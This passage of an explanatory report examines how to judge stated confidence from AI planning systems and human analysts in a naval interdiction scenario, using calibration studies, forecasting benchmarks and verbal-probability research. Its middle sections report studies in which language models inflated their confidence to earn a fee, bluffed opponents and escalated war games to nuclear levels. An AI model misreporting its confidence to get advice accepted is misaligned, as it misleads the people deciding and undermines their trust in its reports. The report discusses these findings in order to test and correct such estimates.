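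Wang and colleagues reran RLCR and found that it helped less than the formula suggests. The average error fell, but the model kept using a handful of high values. After training, its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easy one, while its stated confidence was only 10% lower. They attribute this to the model learning from what it tries during training. If it almost never states 40%, it is almost never rewarded for stating 40% on a hard question. They prove that the push towards any figure is proportional to how often the model states it.

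They therefore added a preparatory stage that shows the model examples with confidence figures spread from low to high. The target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that attempt (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a correct attempt gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The model learns only the confidence figure from wrong attempts, not the faulty reasoning. The table gives their results for the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, which they trained only on mathematics.

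| Training | Brier score, mathematics | Brier score, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Preparatory stage, then RLCR | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

Outside mathematics, the released model scored much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, and RLCR alone did not fix this. Wang and colleagues tested five such reward schemes, and none beat 0.25 on the other subjects until they added the preparatory stage, which brought all five to between 0.22 and 0.24, a small improvement. Judging the cargo of a ship that has switched off its transmitter is even less like a mathematics exam than the reading and general-knowledge questions in those tests, so a supplier's claim to have trained a planning system to be calibrated is a reason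 to ask which subjects it was trained on.

### Advice that changes with the wording and the model

Even when a language model's probability is perfectly calibrated, the advice around it can change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 that put language models into war games. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models responded strongly to how the scenario was framed.

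In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, each company's models kept a recognisable style. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted. A staff that switches to another company's model may therefore get advice that leans differently, although this was an abstract game with no military setting.

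Payne's 2026 study is closer to the prime minister's situation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Payne scored each action on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is a full strategic exchange, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

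GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest move per game was 175, which is nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline and 900, above the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike, in games with one. Claude's median stayed around 850 in both. These results don't show that the deadline alone caused the difference, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios that also differed in other ways, and there were only 12 games with a deadline and 9 without. The models were also playing leaders rather than advising them. Still, the *Orsa* request contains a deadline of four in the morning, and the planning officer could run it again without the deadline to see whether the model still recommends boarding.

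No model in any of the 21 games chose one of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. If models also avoid concessions when giving advice, they may be a poor source for the column on letting the ship go, and a person should write it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a newer set of tests, also covers non-proliferation and arms control, where restraint is more often the sensible answer.

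Smaller changes of wording matter as well. In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted a single sentence of confidence or doubt into a reasoning model's half-finished working and recorded whether the model then answered by itself or passed the problem to a software tool. Across 18 combinations of open models and tasks, the model's rate of tool use typically differed by about 21 percentage points between the two kinds of sentence. For models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, the largest gaps exceeded 60 points. A doubtful sentence made the models more cautious, but whether the inserted sentence changed their behaviour on a problem had little to do with whether they could have solved it alone. The sentence was in the model's own working, not in an officer's request, so rewording a request may not have an effect of the same size.

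A language model's wording can also affect the reader's decision. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) found that when language models presented the same information, a change in phrasing alone could change what the decision-maker chose. The decision-makers were themselves language models, so the study is weak evidence about political leaders.

### A stated confidence that aims to persuade

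All the methods so far rely on the model trying to report its confidence accurately, and none guards against a model that inflates the figure to get its recommendation accepted. Sampling would return the inflated figure twenty times, and self-grading would return it once more. Comparing models would help only if the others did not share the same tendency. A probe like Miao and Ungar's might do better because it reads the model's activations instead of its text, but they did not test it on a model with an incentive to misreport its confidence.

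Payne's models bluffed readily. Before each move they announced what they intended to do, and their moves matched the announcements about 70% of the time. Claude's low-level moves matched 84% of the time, but once the crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. Bluffing is part of that game, however, and the models were deceiving their opponents, not the people they worked for.

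*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on confidence. In its set-up, a user can do a task herself or pay a fee to hand it to an AI agent, which first reports high or low confidence. The agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds. A language model played the agent and was told its true chance of success on every task, so false reports could not come from misjudging its chances. It reported high confidence 98% of the time on tasks it would probably complete, and 56% of the time on tasks it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task were equally common, more than a third of its high-confidence reports would be about tasks it would probably fail.

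The effect persisted on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its confidence averaged 82% and 73% of its answers were right. The fee widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 points to 19. Among answers the model rated at 90% or more, 87% were right without the fee and 74% with it. A leader who saw only those high ratings would have seen nearly the same confidence in both cases.

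Arghal and colleagues also show mathematically why honest reporting is unstable in such a game. If the user believes that the agent is honest, she will put a failure after a high report down to bad luck. A dishonest agent can then exaggerate without penalty, so it will. They calculated that the model's reporting destroyed 68% of what the user could have gained from an honest agent. Even a fully informed, sceptical user could not have avoided about seven-tenths of this loss, because she could discount every high report but couldn't tell which ones were exaggerated.

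This is a single experiment with one model and a simulated user, and the researchers supplied the motive by telling the model about the fee. It shows that a language model can misstate its confidence when it has a financial incentive to do so, but not how often this happens in deployed systems. A naval planning system earns no fee, but its supplier could create a similar motive unintentionally. If the supplier tuned the system on how often staff officers accepted its recommendations, the training would have rewarded it for stating whatever level of confidence got them accepted.

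Proper scoring rules do not settle the matter either, because they can fail to reward honesty when the forecaster also has a stake in the decision. Scoring also requires an outcome, and in the game Arghal and colleagues designed, the user saw a result only when she handed over the task. In principle, an agent could avoid being tested by reporting low confidence, though their model almost never did. Even without deception, a navy that boards only the ships its system rates highly will collect outcomes for the high estimates and almost none for the low ones.

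## Testing stated confidence against a record

Suppose the 80% chance that missile parts are aboard the *Orsa* came from the planning system. The statement is checkable, but the colonel still doesn't know how many of the ships the system rated at 80% in the past carried contraband. A navy that has kept its old estimates and recorded what inspectors later found can look this up in minutes, and the answer may reverse the decision.

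### Working through the navy's log

The staff first collect past statements of the same kind that have since been confirmed or refuted. For the *Orsa*, these would be statements such as "contraband is aboard" about ships that the navy or a port authority later searched. For each statement, they need the system's confidence figure, the date, the model version and the wording of the request, because a different request might have produced a different figure.

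A navy without such a log can build one from old case files. The staff remove everything that arrived after the decision and ask the system for a probability. This only works if the outcome could not have been in the model's training data, so they should use searches that were never made public or that took place after the training cutoff.

Next, they group the statements by stated probability and count how many in each group proved true. The table shows an invented log of 300 ships.

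| System's figure | Ships | Carried contraband | Brier score | Brier score if the system had stated the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 100 | 65 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Of the 100 ships that the system rated at 80%, only 65 carried contraband. The squared error is 0.04 for each of those 65 ships and 0.64 for each of the 35 innocent ones, so the Brier score for the group is

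(65 × 0.04 + 35 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.25

The system would have scored the same by rating every ship in the group at 50%. Its ratings are still somewhat useful for sorting ships, but they are overconfident. Contraband turned up on 65% of the ships it rated at 80% and on 25% of those it rated at 20%.

Recalibration corrects the overstatement by replacing the 80% with 65%, the rate in the log. The group's Brier score falls to 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275, a drop of 0.0225, which is the square of the 15-point gap. The remaining 0.2275 comes from the system's inability to tell which 65 of those 100 ships were guilty, and only better evidence or a better system could reduce it.

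If a prime minister thinks boarding an innocent ship would be three times as bad as seizing the parts would be good, she should board only if the probability that the ship is carrying them is above 75%. At 80%, the expected result of boarding was 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = +0.2. At 65%, it is 0.65 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.4, so she should let the ship go or wait for the drone. The evidence about the *Orsa* is the same, but the system's 80% is now read as 65%.

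A hundred ships are a small sample, so the colonel also needs to know how far the 65% could be off. The 95% confidence interval is the range of long-run rates that would make a count of 65 in 100 unsurprising, and here it runs from about 55% to 74%. Even the top of that range is below 75%. If there had been only 20 ships at 80%, and 13 had carried contraband, the rate would still be 65%, but the interval would run from 43% to 82%, and the colonel could not have ruled out that the system's 80% was right.

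How many ships a navy needs in its log depends on how close the estimate is to the leader's threshold. If the prime minister thought that boarding an innocent ship was only twice as bad as letting a smuggler through, her break-even probability would be 67%. That is inside the interval, so 100 ships would not be enough to show whether the true rate is above her threshold. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten ships that one smuggling ring sent from one port in one month provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ships.

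The 65% is an average for all the ships that the system rated 80%. If the staff have information about the *Orsa* that the system did not have, such as a call they intercepted an hour ago, they can adjust the estimate up or down from 65%.

The last step is to repeat the test on new cases, because a correction nearly always looks better on the cases used to make it. The staff write 65% beside the next 50 ships that the system rates at 80%. If the correction is accurate, about 32 or 33 of those ships should be carrying contraband. If 45 are, the correction no longer fits, and the staff need to find out what changed.

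### How recent language models score

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that one who states probabilities at random scores about 0.333.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a small test of stated confidence, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. For each question, the model had to choose one of four options and state the probability that its choice was right. A model that guesses at random and always says 25% will be right a quarter of the time and score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which the researchers use as their baseline.

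The 200 questions covered four kinds of difficulty. Some were spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others were calculations in which one rounding error gives a wrong answer. A third group asked for an exact word from a well-known book. The last 50 were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on 1 April 2026. The question of what is in the *Orsa*'s crates is most like the one about the kiosk, because cleverness won't help a reader work out the answer.

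One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question. The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracy, gives the score each test-taker would have got by stating the same confidence every time, equal to their overall share of right answers. That column is approximate for the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which refused some of the questions.

| Model | Answers right | Brier score | Score for always stating its share of right answers |
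|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.14 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.117 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 76% | 0.121 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0.131 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71% | 0.133 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 75% | 0.141 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.21 |
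| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.149 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.183 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 0.227 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.25 |

The researchers emphasise that five of the 15 models did worse than the random baseline. That baseline is harder to beat than it looks, because a guesser who always states 25% confidence is usually wrong, and low confidence in wrong answers scores well. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.22, which is worse than the guesser. Claude Opus 4.1, at 0.191, therefore did worse than the baseline even though its confidence figures were informative.

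The last column is a better test of whether the figures helped. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, a user who took the stated confidence at face value would have done no better than one who relied only on the model's overall accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worse than random numbers would have. Nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right. Google released it after the 2.5 models, which scored better.

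Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence figures and was right more often when it gave higher ones. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly said about 25%, slightly below their actual accuracy. But the instructions had told every model that 25 means guessing among the four options, a hint that an officer's request would not contain. The question set is also private, which keeps it out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking it, and the human comparison used only one person. The test left out models that were already public, including GPT-5.5.

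The statement about an exchange of fire within 14 days is a forecast, and models have done much worse at forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events. The models were given only the question, without news or documents, and asked for the probability of "yes". About half the questions had been settled by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025. On the later half, always stating the overall share of "yes" answers would have given an error score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an error 11 to 15% lower. Of two older Qwen models, the larger was no better than the constant forecast and the smaller was worse.

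The researchers split the questions by date because a model may have learned an event's outcome in training. They set the boundary by the earliest Claude training cutoff, March 2025, but they list cutoffs after June 2025 for the other three Claude models, so the training data for those models could include some answers to the later questions. The cutoffs are partly estimates, and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls after the model's release date in the same table. Still, learned answers don't seem to have helped much, because all four Claude models scored slightly better on the later questions than on the earlier ones, and the one with the earliest cutoff scored best.

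Two other findings matter for advice in a crisis. Before the boundary, the models forecast heavily traded questions at least as well as obscure ones. After it, they did worse on the heavily traded ones, so they may be least accurate on the events that attract the most attention. The models' errors also became more alike, with the average correlation between their squared errors on each question rising from 0.42 before the boundary to 0.62 after it. If a staff asks three Claude models about the risk of a clash and gets similar answers, it has learned little more than it would have from one.

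*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that a human crowd forecast much better than three models on 568 questions from Metaculus, a site where volunteers estimate probabilities and can revise them. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, and the volunteers' combined forecast scored 0.084 (lower is better). On the 414 questions classed as clean, presumably because the models could not have seen the outcomes in training, the crowd scored 0.100 and the models scored between 0.212 and 0.248. The worst of those scores is almost the same as a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. When a model gave about 50%, the event usually happened less than half the time.

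These results come from models working from memory, while the planning system has a file on the *Orsa*. Li and colleagues accept that internet access would probably improve their models' scores, and they cite a 2024 system that searched for news and was nearly as accurate as human forecasters. A navy therefore can't know whether its system is as poor as the models in these tests, or better, until it has scored the system on its own cases.

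### How well officials and analysts score

The colonel could ask experienced officers for their own figures instead of using the machine's, but *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives reason to test their estimates as well. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 assessments. Most of the statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

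Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared the officials with members of the public who took the same survey that one of the classes took. Another comparison was with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that used different questions.

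| Stated probability | True, officials | True, online respondents | True, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. 96% of them would have scored better by moving every answer closer to 50%. Overconfidence was also the fault in the navy's log, but it was milder there.

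They were also too inclined to believe whatever statement they saw. For 280 questions, Friedman randomly gave each participant one of two opposite versions. For example, some were asked whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others were asked the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. The models that overstated the chances of events on Metaculus had a similar bias. An officer might check the planning system by asking for the probability that parts are aboard and, separately, the probability that none are. The officer could usefully ask two colleagues the same questions, one each.

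Friedman also tested a remedy by having 689 randomly chosen officials first read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Reading it took two minutes on average. These officials scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read it, and nearly all the gain came from giving less extreme answers. Their average was still worse than 0.25. Each official took the survey only once, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts.

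The study measured quick survey answers, which Friedman presents as a test of intuition. They differ from the judgments an intelligence service makes when it has weeks and several reviewers. The officials were more overconfident on the 2,546 forecasts he scored later than on questions of fact. They did little better when they expressed their confidence in words, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

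Finished intelligence reports have a better record, at least in Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts at the Canadian government's strategic assessment office between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached a number to each forecast in an internal draft, and outside experts later judged whether the event had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, and the AUROC was 0.94. A Brier score for a whole set of forecasts splits into parts, as it did for the group of ships:

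Brier score = score for always stating the overall rate − discrimination + calibration error

The Canadian forecasts have a Brier score of 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074, where the three terms are outcome variance, discrimination and calibration error. The analysts scored well almost entirely because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The analysts' remaining error was underconfidence, the opposite of the officials' error. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that. They were more cautious on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts learn to avoid overstatement because they must defend every judgement to managers and sceptical readers, a pressure that participants in an anonymous survey do not face.

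*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same authors, scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. These were again well calibrated, discriminating and underconfident. The study found no support for the suspicion that analysts had chosen easy things to forecast, such as that a country is very unlikely to start a war within six months. The reports' most authoritative judgements were as accurate as the rest. Both studies cover the same service, and the first covers only one division of it.

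American results are less consistent. According to Friedman, Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgements on nuclear proliferation from National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were very overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts from American intelligence reports and found them overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. They also compared the reports with a prediction market that American intelligence staff ran on a classified network. A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, disputes that comparison.

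#### Why a general correction does not work

Because the Canadian analysts were too timid, Mandel and Barnes recalibrated their forecasts by making them more extreme. They used a formula with one adjustable number, a:

corrected probability = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original probability. If a is above 1, the formula pushes a figure away from 50%, and if a is below 1, it pulls the figure towards 50%. Of the values tested, 2.2 worked best, reducing the average gap between the stated figure and the true rate from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. When the results were rounded to the points on the office's own scale, the gap was 4.6. The rounded version turns an analyst's 75% into 90%, and 90% into 100%. These figures may suit the average forecast but would be dangerous to give a prime minister about any one ship.

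They warn other organisations not to borrow their correction, and the *Orsa* case shows why. With a = 2.2, the correction would raise the system's 80% to 95%. The navy's log supports lowering it to 65%, which needs a value of about 0.45. Even that value does not fit the whole log. The formula treats both ends of the scale alike, so it would also raise the system's 20% to 35%, although only 25% of the ships rated at 20% carried contraband. A system that leans towards "yes" needs a larger correction at the top of the scale than at the bottom, and the navy can calculate one directly from the counts in its log.

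Friedman advises officials to treat anything they consider likely as closer to 60% than to 90%, and to apply the same discount to other people's advice. This is sensible for people whose estimates have never been scored, and on his data it would help nearly everyone, but it would discard information from the Canadian analysts' estimates. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* objects to such general warnings, arguing that intelligence training addresses overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence. Analysts warned only about overconfidence may become vague.

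A colonel also can't know whether to raise or lower an AI system's confidence figures until he has seen that system's record on similar questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench, so deducting 15 points from its figures to be safe would have made them worse. The same deduction would have helped users of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### Where a record runs out

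Wars and naval clashes are too rare to test forecasts of them directly. The staff put the chance of an exchange of fire at 10% if the prime minister orders the boarding and 3% if she doesn't, and her choice may depend on that difference. No navy has records of 200 such crises, but suppose one had 100 at each figure, and shooting followed in ten of the first hundred and three of the second, exactly as forecast. The 95% intervals would still overlap, running from about 5% to 17% and from 1% to 8%.

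The usual way round this is to score forecasts of more common events that depend on similar judgement. Between 2011 and 2015, American intelligence agencies paid for tournaments in which five university groups forecast hundreds of events and competed on their Brier scores. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, written partly by competitors, lists the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea among the subjects. A navy could likewise score a system's forecasts of whether a neighbour's patrol boats will leave harbour or whether a ship will answer a radio call. Good scores would support the 10% and 3% only indirectly, because a system that predicts patrols well may still predict gunfire badly.

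Even forecasts of common events can be scored properly only if their outcomes are clear. About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts that carried numbers were worded too loosely for the experts to say whether they had come true. When Mandel and Barnes counted those as partly true or unknown, the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still good. But they had no way to score these forecasts properly, and a staff that logs statements such as "tensions will rise" will have many more of them.

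The leader's decisions also limit what anyone can learn from the log, because it records few outcomes for ships she lets go. A navy can partly fill this gap by searching a few low-rated ships at random when they call at its own ports, where a search costs little and risks no lives.

Some forecasts change the events they describe. If the system gives a high chance that a neighbour will fire on the boarding party, and the prime minister sends a second warship that deters the neighbour, the forecast will look wrong although it was useful. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because the navy will learn what happened after boarding the ship or after letting it go, but not both. Mandel and Barnes left conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the judgements in the reports, out of their scoring. Their results therefore don't cover the kind of forecast a leader needs most, such as those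 in the "if she orders the boarding" column.

Secrecy limits who can check stated confidence against a record. The supplier of a planning system and independent researchers usually can't see the navy's case files. The people who have access may not want the results. Friedman notes that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on their accuracy because the figures could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Participants at every college he visited said this kind of feedback was new to them.

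A record of past accuracy can become outdated when smugglers and hostile governments react to the system. The navy found contraband on 65% of the ships that the system rated 80% likely to carry it, but that figure holds only while the signs behind the rating stay as reliable as they were. If smugglers learn that a silent transmitter and a photograph of crates attract warships, they can send out decoys. Suppose they add one decoy for every real cargo, and the system rates the decoys at 80% too. Of every 165 ships with that rating, 65 would carry contraband, so the true rate would drop from 65% to 39% even though the system had not changed. The staff would discover this only after several fruitless boardings, and an opponent who wanted to embarrass the government could time the decoys for a crisis.

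A record made on easy questions can mislead about hard ones. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model to state its confidence honestly, but its stated confidence fell only slightly on mathematics problems that it solved far less often. If most of the navy's log consists of harbour searches with good photographs and cooperative port officials, the 65% is probably too generous for a ship at sea with an old photograph and a silent crew. The staff should then look for the cases that resemble the *Orsa* and accept the wider interval that comes with a smaller count.

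Replacing the model can make the record obsolete. When Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.6, the Brier score on ConfidenceBench improved from 0.191 to 0.103. The score worsened slightly on the Polymarket questions, from 0.183 to 0.192, and rose from 0.102 to 0.229 on the 34 questions about geopolitics. That sample is too small to prove that the newer model is worse at geopolitics, but it is enough to show that a navy can't assume an upgrade helps on the questions it cares about, and that a 65% correction from the old model may be too large or too small for the new one. The safest course is to keep the old version in service and run the new one on the same incoming ships until it has its own log.

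## Choosing between words, numbers and ranges

Based on the navy's log, the planning system's 80% for the *Orsa*'s cargo falls to 65%, and the true rate is probably between 55% and 74%. The colonel has to put this on a slide. He could write "likely", "65%", "55–74%" or "likely (55–80%)", which gives the word's official range, or he could draw a shaded bar. The prime minister's break-even probability is 75%, so on this evidence she should not board. Whether she sees that depends on the probability she takes from the slide, and researchers have measured how far readers' estimates differ from the ones writers meant.

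### What readers take the words to mean

In 1964, the year of Kent's essay, 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 officers on policy staffs in the White House, State Department and Pentagon answered a questionnaire about words that express likelihood. According to Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the full version listed 41 expressions. For each one, respondents marked the chance it conveyed, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or rejected the question. Wark counted respondents as agreeing on an expression if at least 70% of the answers were within ten points of the most common answer.

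| Expression | Most common answer, analysts | Most common answer, policy officers | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 90 | 99% | 94% |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80 | 80% | 81% |
| Probably | 75 | 70 | 90% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 20 | 80% | 79% |
| Possibly | 50 | 50 | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 70 | 49% | 55% |

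People agreed fairly well on what the plain words for likelihood meant. Most analysts put "likely" between 60% and 80%, for example, though 17% did not. People disagreed on "possibly", on verbs such as "might" and "we believe", and on "serious possibility", the phrase that had misled the State Department 13 years earlier. Answers for "serious possibility" ranged from 25% to 95%. Policy officers tended to give lower figures than analysts for the stronger words.

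Wark's survey was informal, and he suspected that people who disliked putting numbers on words had not replied, so his results probably overstate the agreement. The survey also covered expressions of time. When analysts wrote "the next few years", 19% of those who answered took it to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. This is a reason to write "within 14 days" instead of "soon" on the *Orsa* slide.

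Scott Barclay and colleagues described a smaller survey in a 1977 handbook on decision analysis. Twenty-three NATO officers accustomed to intelligence reports read sentences that differed only in the probability phrase and gave a percentage for each. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most other phrases.

Professionals still differ in how they interpret probability words. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a training course, using words from Britain's Probability Yardstick. The median reading of "likely" was 70% and of "highly likely" 85%, both within the official bands. But the median reading of "remote chance" was 30%, with some as high as 65%, when the Yardstick defines it as 5% or less. Participants took "realistic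 possibility" to mean 60%, above its band of 40–50%. Part of this may be because they were reading English as a foreign language, though many NATO officers do too.

Health researchers have found the same variation. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies in which people put numbers on such words. It gives an average of 84% for "very likely", with wide variation both between and within studies. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, also a review, reports that several surveys of the literature suggest each person uses a word fairly consistently while different people use it differently, although some studies dispute even the consistency. A colonel who has briefed one prime minister for years may therefore have learned what she means by "likely", but would have to learn this again if an election brought in a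 new prime minister.

Words also suggest a direction, for or against, that numbers lack. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told this was "quite uncertain", although a separate group gave the two phrases the same percentage. "There is some possibility that the crates hold pumps" and "it is not quite certain that the crates hold missile parts" could likewise push a prime minister in opposite directions.

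### What a printed scale changes

Official scales such as the Yardstick are meant to solve this problem, but they work only if readers look at them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested readers of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel's scale defines "likely" as above 66%. In a nationally representative American survey, 21% of readers' best guesses fell within the official ranges when they had no scale, 19% when they had a table of the scale, and 30% when the range appeared in the sentence itself. The average reader took "likely" to mean 54%. In a later survey in many countries, readers opened the link to the table about one time in eight.

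In those climate studies, the probabilities people assigned to the same words also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. A prime minister who came to office promising to stop arms smuggling might likewise take "likely" to mean a higher probability than one who promised to avoid foreign clashes.

The climate scale is a hard test because its ranges overlap. "Likely" runs from 66% to 100% and so includes "very likely". Wintle and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the American Directive 203, whose bands do not overlap. They showed 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences each from American intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, people gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the intended probability.

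Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four formats. Some saw only the words, some had a link to the full scale, some could see a word's range by moving the mouse over it, and some saw the range in brackets after the word. They then calculated how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one.

Wintle and colleagues' measure lowered the scores of readers who interpreted a term more narrowly than its official range. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% would score only 60%, although that range lies entirely inside the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, recalculated the results so that such a reader scored 100%. They also left out answers in which a reader's lowest figure exceeded the highest, whereas Wintle and colleagues had rearranged the numbers.

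| Format | Overlap with the official range, original measure | Overlap, recalculated | Best guess inside the official range, original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range appears under the mouse | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% | 82% |

On every measure, having the scale available helped a little and printing the range in the sentence helped much more. Only 47% of the people with the link clicked on it, and those who did clicked for about two of the eight sentences. They were research volunteers with no deadline. A prime minister at two in the morning is even less likely to turn to a table on the back page, so the colonel should not rely on one.

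Readers had more trouble with negative words such as "unlikely" than with positive ones such as "likely". The standard deviation (a measure of spread) of their best guesses was about 21 points for the negative words and 13 for the positive ones. People who were good with numbers did better, which suggests that some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in numerical skill as well as from the words.

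The order of the word and the number may matter too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, who compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to associate it with outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of what could happen, as if "unlikely" meant "never". When the number came first, their answers spread evenly around the correct one. For the risk of an exchange of fire, this favours "10% (very unlikely)" over "very unlikely (10%)". The experiments covered only "unlikely", so the case for "65% (likely)" is weaker.

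### What a number adds

A reader who knows the scale may still not know what to do. The American band for "likely" runs from 55% to 80%, which includes the prime minister's break-even point of 75%. "Likely" would be correct for a 65% chance, at which she should let the *Orsa* go, and for a 78% chance, at which she should board.

An adviser who replaces a number with a band always loses some accuracy. If statements of a certain kind prove true at a rate p and the leader hears r, her Brier score is worse by (p − r)² on average. A 78% chance heard as 67.5%, the middle of "likely", adds 0.011 to her score. Averaged over every figure in the band, the loss is small, at about 0.005. Readers' disagreement about what the word means adds more, about 0.017 for a spread of 13 points between readers, as in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. Printing the range in brackets reduces the loss from disagreement,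 but only a number removes both losses.

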